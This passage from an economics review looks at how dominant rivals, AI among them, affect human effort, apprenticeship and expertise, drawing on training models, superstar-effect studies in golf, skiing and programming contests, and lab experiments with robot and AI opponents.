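where y₀ is her starting output, Y is a graduate's output and r is the interest rate. The master can choose y₀ by teaching her something for free at the beginning. If she starts low, she stays for a long time but produces little. If she starts high, she produces more but soon leaves. The master does best with y₀ = Y/e, or about 37% of a graduate's output. AI interferes only once it can produce more than that by itself, because an apprentice who starts at 37% is then of no use.

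| AI's output alone | Apprentice's starting output | Years of training | Value to the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37 | 10.0 | 368 |
| 50 | 50 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 80 | 80 | 2.2 | 179 |
| 100 | none | 0 | 0 |

Here a graduate produces 100 a year. If recruiting and settling in an apprentice costs 200, the master stops hiring when AI's output reaches about 77, well before AI matches a graduate. But if an AI that produces 80 alone also raises a graduate's output to 220, the ratio of the graduate's output to the AI's is 2.75, and the apprenticeship is worth about 809, more than twice its original value.

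Garicano and Rayo study a single master and a single novice, while Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices are identical and have no savings. Each works for one expert, absorbs knowledge that can't be written down, and has exactly that expert's skill in the next period. Novices can't borrow to pay for a place with a better expert, because a lender couldn't repossess what they had learned. Wages can't fall below zero, so novices can offer only their labour.

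An expert's project consists of N units of routine work. Machines do I of them, and better than novices could, which leaves N − I for novices. Ide assumes that this number is greater than one, so each working expert trains more than one successor. The skills of the best experts spread, and the weakest experts can no longer afford to hire. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

(N − I)^κ

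where κ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Ide illustrates the model with N = 2.7, I = 1, κ = 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. With these values, output grows by about 30% per period. If automation improves a little and I rises to 1.2, total output immediately rises by 22%, before subtracting the cost of the machines, but growth slows to 22% per period. Four periods later, output is about 5% lower than it would have been without the improvement.

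In this example, the best experts need fewer novices, so some novices go to experts who previously couldn't attract any, and learn less from them. No novice loses her job, so job counts for young workers would not show this lost learning.

Automation also makes expertise more valuable, so novices would pay more to stay with a top expert. But in Ide's model, top experts already pay novices nothing, and novices have no money to offer them. Ide interprets the zero wage as covering unpaid work as well as the long hours and low effective pay of junior bankers or doctors.

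Ide also describes cases in which technology helps. If machines save the best experts enough time to run more projects, those experts may train more novices in total even though each project needs fewer. New kinds of work that require novices also speed up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how technology changes who learns from whom.

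Both models apply only partly to contest training. Tsimerman needed a blackboard and free afternoons, and no employer had to find his early work useful. Mentors still matter in the later stages of training. Ide cites a study of a Fortune 500 company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Strong olympiad students wouldn't make up for missing apprenticeships if they then had nobody to learn from.

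### When checking is the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues put practice and oversight into the same model. They assume that a stock of expertise, S, changes over time according to

δ × E^x × (W + σP)^(1 − x) − d × S

E is time spent on formal study, W is time spent on routine work, and P is time spent practising to learn. The fidelity of practice, σ, runs from 0 for useless exercises to 1 for practice as good as real work. The exponent x measures how much theory matters, δ sets the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise fades.

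Suppose x is one half and beginners learn only from study and routine work. If firms automate three quarters of the routine work, expertise eventually falls by half. Practice can make up the difference, but when σ is 0.5, replacing each lost hour of work takes two hours of practice. Catalini and colleagues hope that AI will provide realistic simulations and so raise σ. They describe the change as a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice".

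Preparing for a contest fits the paper's definition of practice, although its examples are mock trials and start-up programmes. By the same equation, an extra hour of practice adds more expertise when beginners have little routine work to learn from. Contests would therefore become more valuable for training at the same time as AI made them harder to win.

Their formula for the cost of checking a piece of AI work is

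w × t / S

where w is the expert's pay, which rises with expertise, and t is the time before a mistake would normally come to light. An expert can often foresee a problem that others would discover only years later, which is why more expertise lowers the cost. But if one expert has twice the expertise of another and earns three times as much, her checking costs 50% more. When checking costs more than the task is worth, a firm has a reason to use the AI's work unchecked and let others bear some of the risk.

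The model assumes that good checking requires expertise, so it can't test whether that is true. It does show how a shortage of checkers could persist. Higher pay attracts people to the work, but it also reduces how much checking firms will buy.

### Would higher pay bring people back?

A shortage of experts should at least partly correct itself, because employers have to pay more for experts when fewer people train. In the two-stage example, training becomes worthwhile again if the skill's value outside the contest rises from 5 to 7, even though the contest still pays only 4. A modest number of well-trained checkers might be enough, so not everyone has to respond to the higher pay.

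Higher pay for experts doesn't necessarily benefit those who would have to train them. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that a firm in a competitive market won't pay for general training, because a trained worker can take her skill to any employer and demand what it is worth. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of Goldman Sachs paying to train analysts for JPMorgan. Law firms fund training by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by first-year associates. If AI takes over that review, the firms lose this income, and higher pay for partners doesn't replace it.

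*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) finds a partial exception. In its model, firms keep people involved in AI-assisted work so that someone can take over when the AI fails. If workers can't change employers, a firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If workers can change employers and firms can't compete on pay, a firm may offer more practice to attract them. Competition between employers can therefore increase training when workers care strongly about what a job will teach them. But the practice may then go mainly to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, rather than to beginners.

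Firms might automate the entry-level work that beginners learn from even if beginners could accept lower pay. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an industry in which workers learn from the tasks that firms leave to them and later become managers. In the model, one worker's pay cut is too small to change a firm's decision to automate, and no firm considers how its decision affects the industry's future managers.

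When people can learn a great deal on the job, this model has two stable states. In one, firms automate little, and workers learn quickly and become managers who use technology to create more tasks for beginners. Cheaper technology then increases learning. In the other, firms automate heavily and people learn little. Cheaper technology can then push learning to zero, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap". Firms make about the same profit in both states, so they have little financial reason to leave the trap. Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidizing the creation of new tasks at the same rate. When people can learn only a little on the job, the model has one stable state, and this form of the trap doesn't arise.

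The cost of AI checking may also limit how much human checkers can earn. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hand checking to AI systems when people become too expensive. They argue this is dangerous because an AI checker is likely to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. A firm that doesn't bear all the losses from those errors may still choose the cheaper check. Experts' pay could then stay low even as society needs more experts.

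Time is a further obstacle. A shortage today raises pay today, but a student who starts now will earn that pay only after years of training. She also has to guess whether AI will make the skill worthless first. Suppose training takes T years, the skill then pays w a year, the interest rate is r, and there is a constant yearly risk h that AI will end the demand for it. Today, the skill is worth

w × e^(−(r + h)T) / (r + h)

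With eight years of training, pay of 3 a year and interest at 5%, the result is very sensitive to h.

| Yearly risk that the skill stops paying (h) | Value of the skill today |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40.2 |
| 10% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 1.6 |

The student in the two-stage example needs a little over 6. She trains without hesitation if she sees no risk, and is close to indifferent at 10%. At 20%, her future pay would have to rise from 3 to about 11 for her to train. If enough students think this way, a shortage can coexist with very high pay, even if their fears turn out to be wrong.

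The risk that matters here is that people will stop paying for the skill. A student who agrees with Tsimerman that AI will soon be better than mathematicians at mathematics might still expect employers to want people who can check proofs. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to doubt that such work would last, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who corrects an AI system produces data that helps developers automate her job. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their corrections, but each gains by selling hers before someone else does.

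Expectations can also be too slow to change. In *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), a planner divides students' time between two skills based on the wages each earned at an initial level of AI. AI makes one skill easier to teach, so the planner gives it more time as AI advances, without noticing that AI is also reducing what the skill earns. Students then spend too much time on that skill and too little on the other. A shortage of people able to check AI's work could therefore develop even if the total amount of training stayed the same.

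## Field studies of dominant human competitors

Economists have tested the discouragement effect outside the laboratory mainly in professional sport, where scores are public and one athlete sometimes wins far more often than anyone else. The superstar effect is the change in other competitors' performance when such an athlete takes part. This change can come from nerves, imitation and changes of tactics as well as effort.

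### Tiger Woods and the other golfers

Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the best-known of these studies, uses scores from 1999 to 2006 on the PGA Tour, the main American circuit for professional men's golf. Tiger Woods dominated the tour then but skipped many tournaments. Brown could therefore compare a golfer's scores on the same course when Woods was playing and when he wasn't, after adjusting for factors such as the weather and the strength of the field.

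Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) reports that Brown found other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round, and about 0.8 strokes worse over a four-round tournament, when Tiger Woods took part. "Exempt" golfers, whose past results qualified them automatically for every tournament, scored nearly one stroke worse. Golfers who had to qualify each time, and who mostly had no realistic chance of winning, showed no statistically significant change.

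One stroke is a small part of the roughly 280 a professional takes in a tournament, but it affects prize money. Brown estimated that Woods would have earned $43.2 million over the period instead of $48.1 million if every exempt golfer had played one stroke better in the tournaments he entered.

The effect grew when Woods was playing well and disappeared during his slumps. This fits the theory, since a star in poor form barely reduces other players' chances of winning. It also counts against the idea that crowds and television cameras caused the bad scores, because Woods presumably still attracted them in a slump.

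Brown also checked whether golfers took more risks when competing against Woods. A golfer who thinks that only an extraordinary round will beat him might attempt difficult shots, and so score worse on average without trying any less. Hole-by-hole records from 2002 to 2006 showed no sign of riskier play, and Brown found no statistically significant evidence of intimidation. She concluded that golfers made less effort, for example by practising less on the course beforehand or taking less care over each shot.

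But she inferred this from scores and did not observe effort directly. Several tour players told her the results didn't surprise them, and a few thought the cause was "trying too hard".

### How solid is the golf result?

Woods tended to play in harder tournaments, which accounts for most of the raw difference in other golfers' scores when he played. Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis with their own data and found that golfers in the world's top 20 averaged 7.6 strokes under par in tournaments without Woods and 1.6 under par in tournaments with him. After they adjusted for the course, the weather, the prize money and the strength of the field, the gap shrank from six strokes to about 1.1. A modest error in adjusting for difficulty could therefore be as large as the superstar effect.

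Brown answered this concern by arguing that a harder course would also hurt the weaker golfers, whose scores did not change. That answer is less convincing for the published estimates that Babington and colleagues reprint. In those estimates, golfers outside the top 200 scored 0.6 strokes worse over a tournament when Woods played, which is not statistically distinguishable from either zero or the average loss of 0.8.

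Connolly and Rendleman raised two further objections in a 2014 comment. Brown had left out some tournaments that met her own criteria, and the effect weakened when they added them. They also thought she had overstated the precision of her estimates. Suppose wind adds two strokes to everyone's score at one tournament. A hundred golfers have worse scores for the same reason, and an analyst who treats those scores as independent evidence will be far too confident. Brown's calculation allowed for a golfer having a good or bad year, but not for shared conditions at a tournament. She had reported that changing this assumption made little difference to her findings.

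Babington and colleagues allowed for both problems and extended the analysis to Annika Sörenstam in women's golf and to Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. They could not reject a superstar effect of zero on highly ranked rivals in any of these settings.

Failing to reject zero does not show that the effect is zero. The table gives their estimates for top-ranked rivals, with 95% ranges calculated from their most cautious standard errors. Positive numbers mean rivals did worse when the star competed.

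| Setting | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Men's golf, first round (Woods) | 0.7 strokes | 0.0 to 1.4 |
| Men's golf, whole tournament (Woods) | 1.1 strokes | −0.9 to 3.1 |
| Women's golf, first round (Sörenstam) | 0.1 strokes | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| Women's golf, whole tournament (Sörenstam) | −0.6 strokes | −2.4 to 1.3 |
| Men's downhill skiing (Maier) | 1.3 seconds | −3.0 to 5.5 |
| Women's downhill skiing (Vonn) | −0.9 seconds | −7.9 to 6.0 |

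Brown's estimate of 0.8 strokes over a tournament lies inside the ranges for both men's and women's golf. The skiing ranges are so wide that they rule out almost no effects of interest, since ski races are often decided by tenths of a second. The first-round estimate for Woods also supports Brown's finding more than the paper's summary suggests. Under the strictest assumptions, it is still significant at the 5% level in the sample closest to hers, and falls just short of that level with the extra tournaments.

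First-round scores are probably the better test, because every golfer has one. Tournament totals leave out golfers who missed the cut after two rounds, including any who gave up in the first.

One clear pattern in the skiing results is that lower-ranked skiers were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to finish the downhill when Maier raced. Babington and colleagues read this as a sign that weaker athletes do better when a star competes, perhaps because they watch the line he takes in practice runs. But these skiers were also about two seconds slower, although that estimate is imprecise. Finishing more often but more slowly could also mean that they skied more cautiously.

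### Playing beside Woods

Golfers play in small groups, so researchers can study the effect of playing alongside a star separately from his effect on competition for the prize. In the first two rounds of PGA tournaments, organisers draw groups of three at random from players in the same broad category. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009), in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, used these draws and found no evidence that better partners improve a golfer's score. They could rule out an improvement of more than 0.043 strokes for each stroke by which the partners were better. Babington and colleagues report that the same team also found no harm from playing alongside Woods.

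For 1998 to 2001, by contrast, an early version of Connolly and Rendleman's paper, *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008), estimated that playing in Woods's group added 0.462 strokes a round to a player's score. The later version, *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour* (2008), described his effect on the whole field as statistically significant but of little practical importance. The random draws deserve more weight as evidence about the effect of a playing partner, because in the last two rounds organisers group players by score, so those who play with Woods then are an unusual selection.

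The null result for random pairings is evidence against nerves as the cause of the superstar effect, but it doesn't test discouragement. Woods lowers a golfer's chance of winning by the same amount whether the two play together or an hour apart. If golfers respond to their chances, as tournament models assume, the whole field should respond, and comparing his partners with everyone else would show no difference. Babington and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the null result as a reason to doubt the superstar effect altogether.

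Guryan and colleagues suggest that people who are easily affected by others may never reach the professional tour, or that professionals learn with experience to ignore the people they play with. Either way, elite athletes would be a poor guide to how a fourteen-year-old reacts to an unbeatable rival.

### Why other sports give other answers

Studies of other sports have found effects in both directions. Bilen and Matros found that chess players did worse when a superstar was present. Hill found that sprinters ran faster, and Yamane and Hayashi found a positive effect among swimmers. In gymnastics, Meissner, Rai and Rotthoff found that a superstar's presence reduced performance and risk-taking.

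Sprinters and swimmers race side by side, so a fast rival can set the pace. Guryan and colleagues trace this idea to an 1898 study by Triplett, who noticed that cyclists rode faster against each other than against the clock. Because of pacing, Babington and colleagues left out sprinting and swimming and chose sports in which athletes compete one at a time. Pacing would explain why the positive results come from races. But it doesn't help someone writing a proof or a program, because knowing that a machine has already finished doesn't teach them how to proceed.

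Another explanation is that the effect of a strong competitor depends on the task. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that other people's presence improves performance on well-practised tasks and worsens it on complex ones. The results from sprinting and chess fit this theory well, but those from gymnastics and professional golf fit it poorly. Gymnasts rehearse their routines for months and professional golfers practise for a lifetime, so by this theory strong competitors should help them.

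The size of the star's lead matters in theory, and Brown's effect disappeared during Woods's slumps, which suggests that it matters in practice too. But it doesn't explain the differences between sports. During the years that Babington and colleagues studied, Sörenstam won 72 times and her nearest rival 31 times. Woods had a smaller lead, with 79 wins to 42, but the evidence of a superstar effect is clearer on his tour.

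Prizes don't explain these results either. On the PGA Tour, the winner takes 18% of the purse, the runner-up takes 10.8%, and roughly half of the entrants win something. World Cup skiing paid only the top ten in most races, and the winner took about a third of the purse. A dominant skier should therefore have discouraged rivals more than a dominant golfer did, but the skiing data are too noisy to test this fairly.

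Part of the answer may be how much effort competitors can save by trying less during the event. A sprinter who has already travelled to the stadium saves almost none by easing off for ten seconds, because nearly all of the effort goes into the months of training beforehand. A golfer can prepare less carefully over four days, and a chess player can settle for an early draw instead of calculating for hours. If this is right, race times are a particularly poor measure of discouragement, because a discouraged sprinter would have trained less or stayed at home.

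### Programmers in random rooms

Evidence from outside sport is scarce, as Hernández-Julián and Peters note in a study of classrooms. The best of it comes from TopCoder, an online platform whose regular contests gave programmers 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder randomly assigned entrants to virtual rooms of up to 20 people and ranked them within each room. Competitors could see the skill ratings of everyone in their room. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the golf studies, where the star decides when to play.

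*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) used data on 755 cash-prize contests and 2,775 contestants to measure how scores changed when a few more people competed in the same room. The least skilled contestants' scores hardly changed, those in the middle and upper-middle did worse, and the very best did better. The contestants who did better accounted for only about 5% of the observations.

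Boudreau and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. An extra rival makes little difference to someone who was going to lose anyway, while a favourite has to work a little harder to stay ahead. Using the fitted model, they estimated that enlarging a room from 14 people to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points and raise the top score by 386. The larger room would therefore be better for a sponsor who wants one excellent program, but worse for getting many people to practise hard.

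The extra competitors in that study were usually ordinary ones. An earlier working paper, *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2012), estimated the effect of superstars separately. It predicted each contestant's score from past results and counted as superstars those whose predicted scores were clearly above the rest of their room. An additional ordinary competitor lowered everyone else's score by 2.6 points on average, and an additional superstar lowered it by 5.7. The three problems were usually worth 1,750 points in total, so these average effects are small.

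The drop in scores when superstars competed was much larger for strong programmers just below the top, roughly between the 83rd and 94th percentiles of ability. They lost about 20 points for each additional superstar, mostly on the hardest problem. A few even better programmers, close to the superstars in ability, scored higher when a superstar was present.

Unlike golf scores, the platform's records also show what the strong programmers did differently. For each additional star in the room, they submitted wrong solutions about 5% more often. They were no less likely to open the hardest problem when there were more stars, and they spent no less time on it. They also didn't rush their answers, as someone gambling on speed would have. Those who failed to submit a solution were just as likely, however many stars were present, to go on to the final phase, in which contestants look for mistakes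 in one another's programs.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest that pressure disrupted the competitors' thinking, or that they worked just as long but concentrated less. Only the second is a loss of effort. The result gives some support to the golfers who told Brown that Woods's rivals were trying too hard. It also means a fall in scores, by itself, is weak evidence that people have stopped trying.

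These programmers competed for more than prize money. About 80% of the contests in the working paper paid nothing. In the later paper, only the first two places paid cash, but the model fits best when contestants value a place in the top ten and make some effort regardless of rank. Employers such as Google and Facebook used the ratings to find recruits. Losing to a much stronger opponent didn't by itself lower a contestant's rating, because the rating system compared each result with the predicted one. An organiser who let an AI into such a contest could protect human contestants' ratings in the same way.

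Both papers cover only TopCoder's upper division. Boudreau and colleagues excluded beginners and low-rated programmers because their scores would partly reflect learning how the contests worked. That makes sense for measuring effort, but it means the results don't cover newcomers. One hint about them comes from the working paper, which reports that TopCoder kept its rooms small partly because early members had said larger ones were intimidating and discouraging.

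### Learning from the winner

A star competitor can also teach others. TopCoder published contestants' programs after each contest, and members wrote commentaries on the different solutions. One highly rated member, an engineer at Google, wrote that the competitions had taught him more about computer science and programming than all his university courses.

Zhang, Singh and Ghose tested this kind of learning in crowdsourcing contests for software design, following the same people over several years. They found contestants improved more after competing against a superstar and were more likely to win later contests. In their model, newcomers do better in the long run if they face superstars early, even though it costs them some prize money.

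Of the contest studies' findings, this result comes closest to measuring skill investment, and it suggests the opposite of discouragement. Competing against a star can make a contestant lose now but improve by the next year. Contestants chose which contests to enter, though, so some who faced superstars may have been unusually ambitious and likely to improve anyway. Anyone a star drove away for good would also have no later results to compare.

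An AI entrant could teach in the same way if its solutions were public and people could follow them. TopCoder routinely published solutions, but an AI's owner has no particular reason to do so. People also need a reason to study the solutions. For TopCoder members, part of the reason was that the star's methods might help them beat other people in later contests.

### When the star never leaves

Babington and colleagues considered studying professional darts, which Phil Taylor had dominated since the early 1990s. They decided against it because his dominance was so long and complete that there was too little variation to show how his presence affected rivals. An AI system that takes part in every contest of some kind will create the same difficulty. Its influence will be greatest then, but researchers will have no contests without it for comparison.

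A golfer who expects to lose to Woods one week can save his energy for a tournament that Woods is skipping. Comparing tournaments with and without Woods may therefore exaggerate how much the golfer cuts back over the season. People competing against AI can't shift their effort this way if AI enters every contest.

Over a career, rivals can wait for a star to get injured, grow old or retire. Maier missed the 2002 and 2003 seasons after a motorcycle accident, and many of Stephan Eberharter's 29 World Cup wins came in those two years. Teenage boys who took up skiing while Maier was dominant could expect him to be gone by the time they were ready to compete for the top places, but teenagers who take up competitive programming now have no reason to expect AI systems to get worse.

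A deeper limitation of the with-and-without comparison is that it can't show whether Woods changed how much his rivals trained. Suppose Woods's success made first prizes so rare for a rival that he practised much less every winter. The rival would then play worse in all his tournaments, whether or not Woods was there, and the difference between the two sets of scores would stay the same. It would also stay the same if Woods inspired him to practise more. Brown's method can detect only changes that depend on whether the star is playing, so even a perfectly measured superstar effect of zero would be compatible with a large increase or decrease in practice.

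These studies also provide little evidence about judged markets. Babington and colleagues excluded every sport in which judges award part of the score, because judges' tastes make performance hard to measure and because some judges have been corrupt. The negative result from gymnastics suggests that a star can matter in judged contests too. But gymnastics judges work from a published code of points, so the result may not apply to readers choosing a novel, who have no such code.

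### What happens to a field when its star dies

Research on scientists comes closer to showing who enters a field over several years. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Early deaths are useful here because scientists don't time them in response to the state of the field, as they might time their retirement.

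After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the affected fields. Scientists who had not collaborated with the star published 8.6% more on average across the fields of 452 stars in the working-paper version. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while the star was alive.

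Golf tournaments can't show this kind of deterrence, because the outsiders had stayed out of the star's field altogether. The fall in collaborators' output shows that the star had also been helping some people produce while keeping others out. AI could similarly divide people if it raised the output of those who worked with it and deterred those who would have to compete against it.

These barriers, however, may exist only in human institutions. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers all impeded entry, and that outsiders entered only fields where they could expect a less hostile reception. Stars and their allies can influence who gets grants and whose papers appear in journals. An AI system that wins a programming contest has no such allies among the referees. It could still keep people away by making success unlikely, but the evidence from scientists'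 deaths doesn't isolate that mechanism.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2016) studied what happened when biology departments hired a star, rather than when a star died. They found that the hire affected a department more through the people it recruited afterwards than through the work of those already there. These stars were colleagues, whose presence can attract good applicants, so a dominant rival may not affect entry in the same direction. Still, the larger effect on recruitment suggests that the contest studies may miss much of a rival's effect, because nearly all of them measure people who are already competing.

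Even the evidence from star scientists' deaths concerns people who had finished their training. A biologist who enters a star's field after the star dies was already a biologist, and her move may take a researcher away from another field. Counts of papers by field can't show whether a student who saw no room in the star's field chose another branch of biology or left science.

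## Laboratory experiments with machine opponents

Researchers can set a machine opponent's strength at random, as they could not with Tiger Woods, and measure how hard people work against it.

### A robot arm that counts letters

In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019) had 60 people at Cornell University, nearly all students, compete against a robot arm for money. Each competitor got a string of 20 characters, counted the Gs and put a block in the bin marked with that number, which was 3, 4 or 5. A correct answer earned a point, and after a wrong one the person had to wait ten seconds before submitting again. Everyone played ten two-minute rounds. The prize varied at random between $0.10 and $3.80. The robot's speed varied too, giving it final scores of roughly 5 to 45, while people averaged about 20.

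A lottery then decided whether the person got the prize. Her chance of winning, in per cent, was

50 + h − r

where h was her score and r the robot's. With a score of 20, she had a 65% chance against a robot that scored 5 and a 25% chance against one that scored 45. In both cases, one more point would have raised her chance by exactly one percentage point, which is worth two cents when the prize is $2.

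The lottery rule therefore removes the usual reason people get discouraged, which is that extra effort is less likely to change the result. Someone who cares only about the money and the effort of counting should work equally hard against a fast robot and a slow one.

People scored slightly lower against fast robots. Raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 lowered the human score by an average of 1.72 points, or 8.4%, and this effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

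### Loss aversion

Kshirsagar and colleagues designed the experiment to test for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their theory, people judge losses against what they expected, so failing to win $2 is more disappointing after a 90% chance of winning than after a 10% chance. The theory also holds that people foresee this disappointment and choose their effort partly to limit it.

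If a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain, a chance p of winning a prize v is worth

v × p − (λ − 1) × v × p × (1 − p)

The second term is the expected loss from disappointment, which is highest at even odds. When a person's chance of winning is below 50%, working harder brings her closer to even odds, so it raises her hopes and increases the expected loss. Above 50%, working harder makes disappointment less likely. The table shows the result for a $2 prize and a person with 20 points, if losses count double (λ = 2).

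| Robot's score | Person's chance | Value of one more point without loss aversion | Value of one more point with loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 2.0 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 25 | 45% | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 45 | 25% | 2.0 cents | 1.0 cent |

The results for prize size fit this explanation badly. If it were right, people should work harder for bigger prizes, and a fast robot should discourage them more when the prize is big. But raising the prize from $0.10 to $3.80 added only about 1.15 points to the human score, which could be chance (p = 0.073), and the robot's effect was no stronger for big prizes. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to win each round regardless of the prize.

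They also think the robotic voice that read out the person's current chance of winning every five seconds may have drawn attention to the odds and away from the money. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that such reminders matter. In *Varying reference-point salience*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2025) found that professionals with positive expectations outperformed those with negative ones only when the benchmark for those expectations was easy to notice. People competing against an AI whose score they can't see might therefore react less than the Cornell students did.

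Another possibility is that some participants misjudged the rule. One wrote that when the robot's projected score was high, "I worked less hard as my efforts would have less gain". That would be sensible in most contests, but in this one each point brought the same gain regardless of the robot's score. Participants had taken a quiz on the rule, but they may still have followed habits from ordinary contests.

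A faster robot also lowered people's confidence in their ability to do the task well, which they rated from 1 to 7 after each round. The rating was about 0.9 points lower after a round against the fastest robot than after one against the slowest, and almost all of the difference remained after adjusting for the person's own score. A lasting loss of confidence could put people off training. But the robot's speed changed every round and the ratings changed with it, so the drop looks more like a passing reaction than a lasting change in how people see their ability.

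### The same contest between people

The lottery rule came from an earlier experiment in which people competed against each other. In *A Structural Analysis of Disappointment Aversion in a Real Effort Competition*, Gill and Prowse (2012) put 120 Oxford students into pairs. The first player had two minutes to drag up to 48 sliders on a screen to their midpoints. The second player saw the first player's score and then did the same task. Second players did less when the first player had done well, and the effect was stronger for bigger prizes, as loss aversion predicts. The effect was not statistically significant for prizes under £2.

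Kshirsagar and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that each extra point by the first player lowered the second player's score by 0.045 on average, close to the 0.043 for each extra point by the robot. The tasks differ and the estimate for human opponents is imprecise, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

A much larger repeat of the slider experiment did not reproduce the effect. Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2018), in *Disappointment Aversion and Social Comparisons in a Real-Effort Competition*, recruited 540 people and analysed 357 in the second player's role, compared with 59 in the original. In the original estimates, the first player completing ten more sliders lowered the second player's score by about 1.5 when the prize was £3.90. In the repeat, second players hardly responded to the first player's score at any prize.

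This makes loss aversion a doubtful general explanation for discouragement. The robot result could still be right, since participants in that experiment worked alongside their opponent and heard their odds. However, the result comes from 60 people in one laboratory.

Gächter and colleagues also replaced the first player with a "given number" for some participants, and these participants behaved much like those facing a person. Some of the Cornell students also saw their opponent as little more than a number. One called the robot arm a prop and said the real opponent was "just a counter going up at a steady rate".

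### When a better robot helps

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, repeated the robot experiment with 60 more students and changed one sign in the formula. The person's chance of winning was now h + r per cent, so a faster robot helped her. Each extra point she scored still raised her chance by one percentage point.

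Under this rule, people did not slow down against faster robots. When the robot's score was 40 points higher, people scored about 0.9 points more, an increase that could be due to chance. The difference between the two experiments is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). The robot's effect on people's confidence in their own ability also shrank to about a third of its size in the earlier experiment.

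This counts against some rival explanations for the original result. If a fast robot distracted people, or set a target so high that they gave up, it should have done so under either rule. But the follow-up doesn't distinguish loss aversion from a mistaken belief that effort is wasted when the odds are poor, because both predict more effort when the chance of winning is higher. The two experiments also took place at least eight months apart, and students were not randomly assigned between them.

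Dreyfuss and colleagues apply the distinction to an online market for graphic design. AI designers could take customers from human designers, or they could attract so many new customers that the humans earned more. The market's owner could make the humans better off by charging customers a subscription and paying human designers a fixed share of it. Contest organisers could do something similar, such as increasing the prize fund for humans when an AI entry attracts sponsors.

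### Telling people what they are facing

In most contests, people know something about an AI opponent before it acts. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested whether an opponent's description alone changes how people compete. They recruited 1,395 people in Britain for an online auction with a prize of 100 points. Two players raised their bids in steps of 5 and both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

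Bids in such auctions can keep rising past the value of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a player has bid 95 against her opponent's 100. She loses 95 if she stops, but only 5 if she bids 105 and wins. Her opponent then faces the same choice. Over 30 rounds, 14% of pairs had an average closing price higher than the value of the prize.

Some participants read that their opponent was a person, an AI, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally. Others read that it was equally likely to be either of two types, or simply that it was "an opponent". All of these descriptions were true. Each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so Ferraz and Houf could estimate the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent.

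| Possible opponent named in the description | Change in the median closing price, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7% |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% |
| "An AI" | −3.2%, not statistically significant |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3%, not statistically significant |

The plain "AI" label may still have had an effect. Its reported p-value of 0.28 implies a 95% range of roughly −9% to +3%, which includes the estimate for the optimising machine. Different descriptions were also tested in separate sessions, some weeks apart, so other differences between sessions may have contributed to the results.

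Of those told that their opponent was certainly human, 61% guessed afterwards that it had been an AI, so the labels didn't work only by convincing people. Ferraz and Houf suggest that a possible human rival makes people want to compete, while persisting against an optimal machine seems futile. A system that has just beaten the world's best programmers probably sounds more like the optimising machine than like an opponent labelled only "AI".

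Lower bids in this auction don't necessarily mean less useful work, because a bid produces nothing. If a round ends with bids of 55 and 50, the players have paid 105 in total for a prize worth 100, so they would have been better off bidding less. The labels mainly changed how often people raised their bids while already ahead, not how often they answered a rival's bid. Some bidding was also nearly free, because anyone who finished with a negative balance simply got no bonus. By contrast, a programmer who cuts back can miss out on improving both her program and her skill.

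### Language models as rivals

Some newer experiments with language models measure strategy rather than effort. In *Not Yet* (2026), participants divided 100 trips among nine states. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants chose a number in a guessing game against ChatGPT and Claude. People can think harder about such choices, but they can't improve their entries by working more.

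The experiment in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) was closer to a market in which people judge the work. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and other participants said how much they would pay to play them. The buyers offered an average of 37 cents for these games and 47 cents for games that an AI had designed alone. Another 180 producers from creative industries, including game developers, did not beat the AI either.

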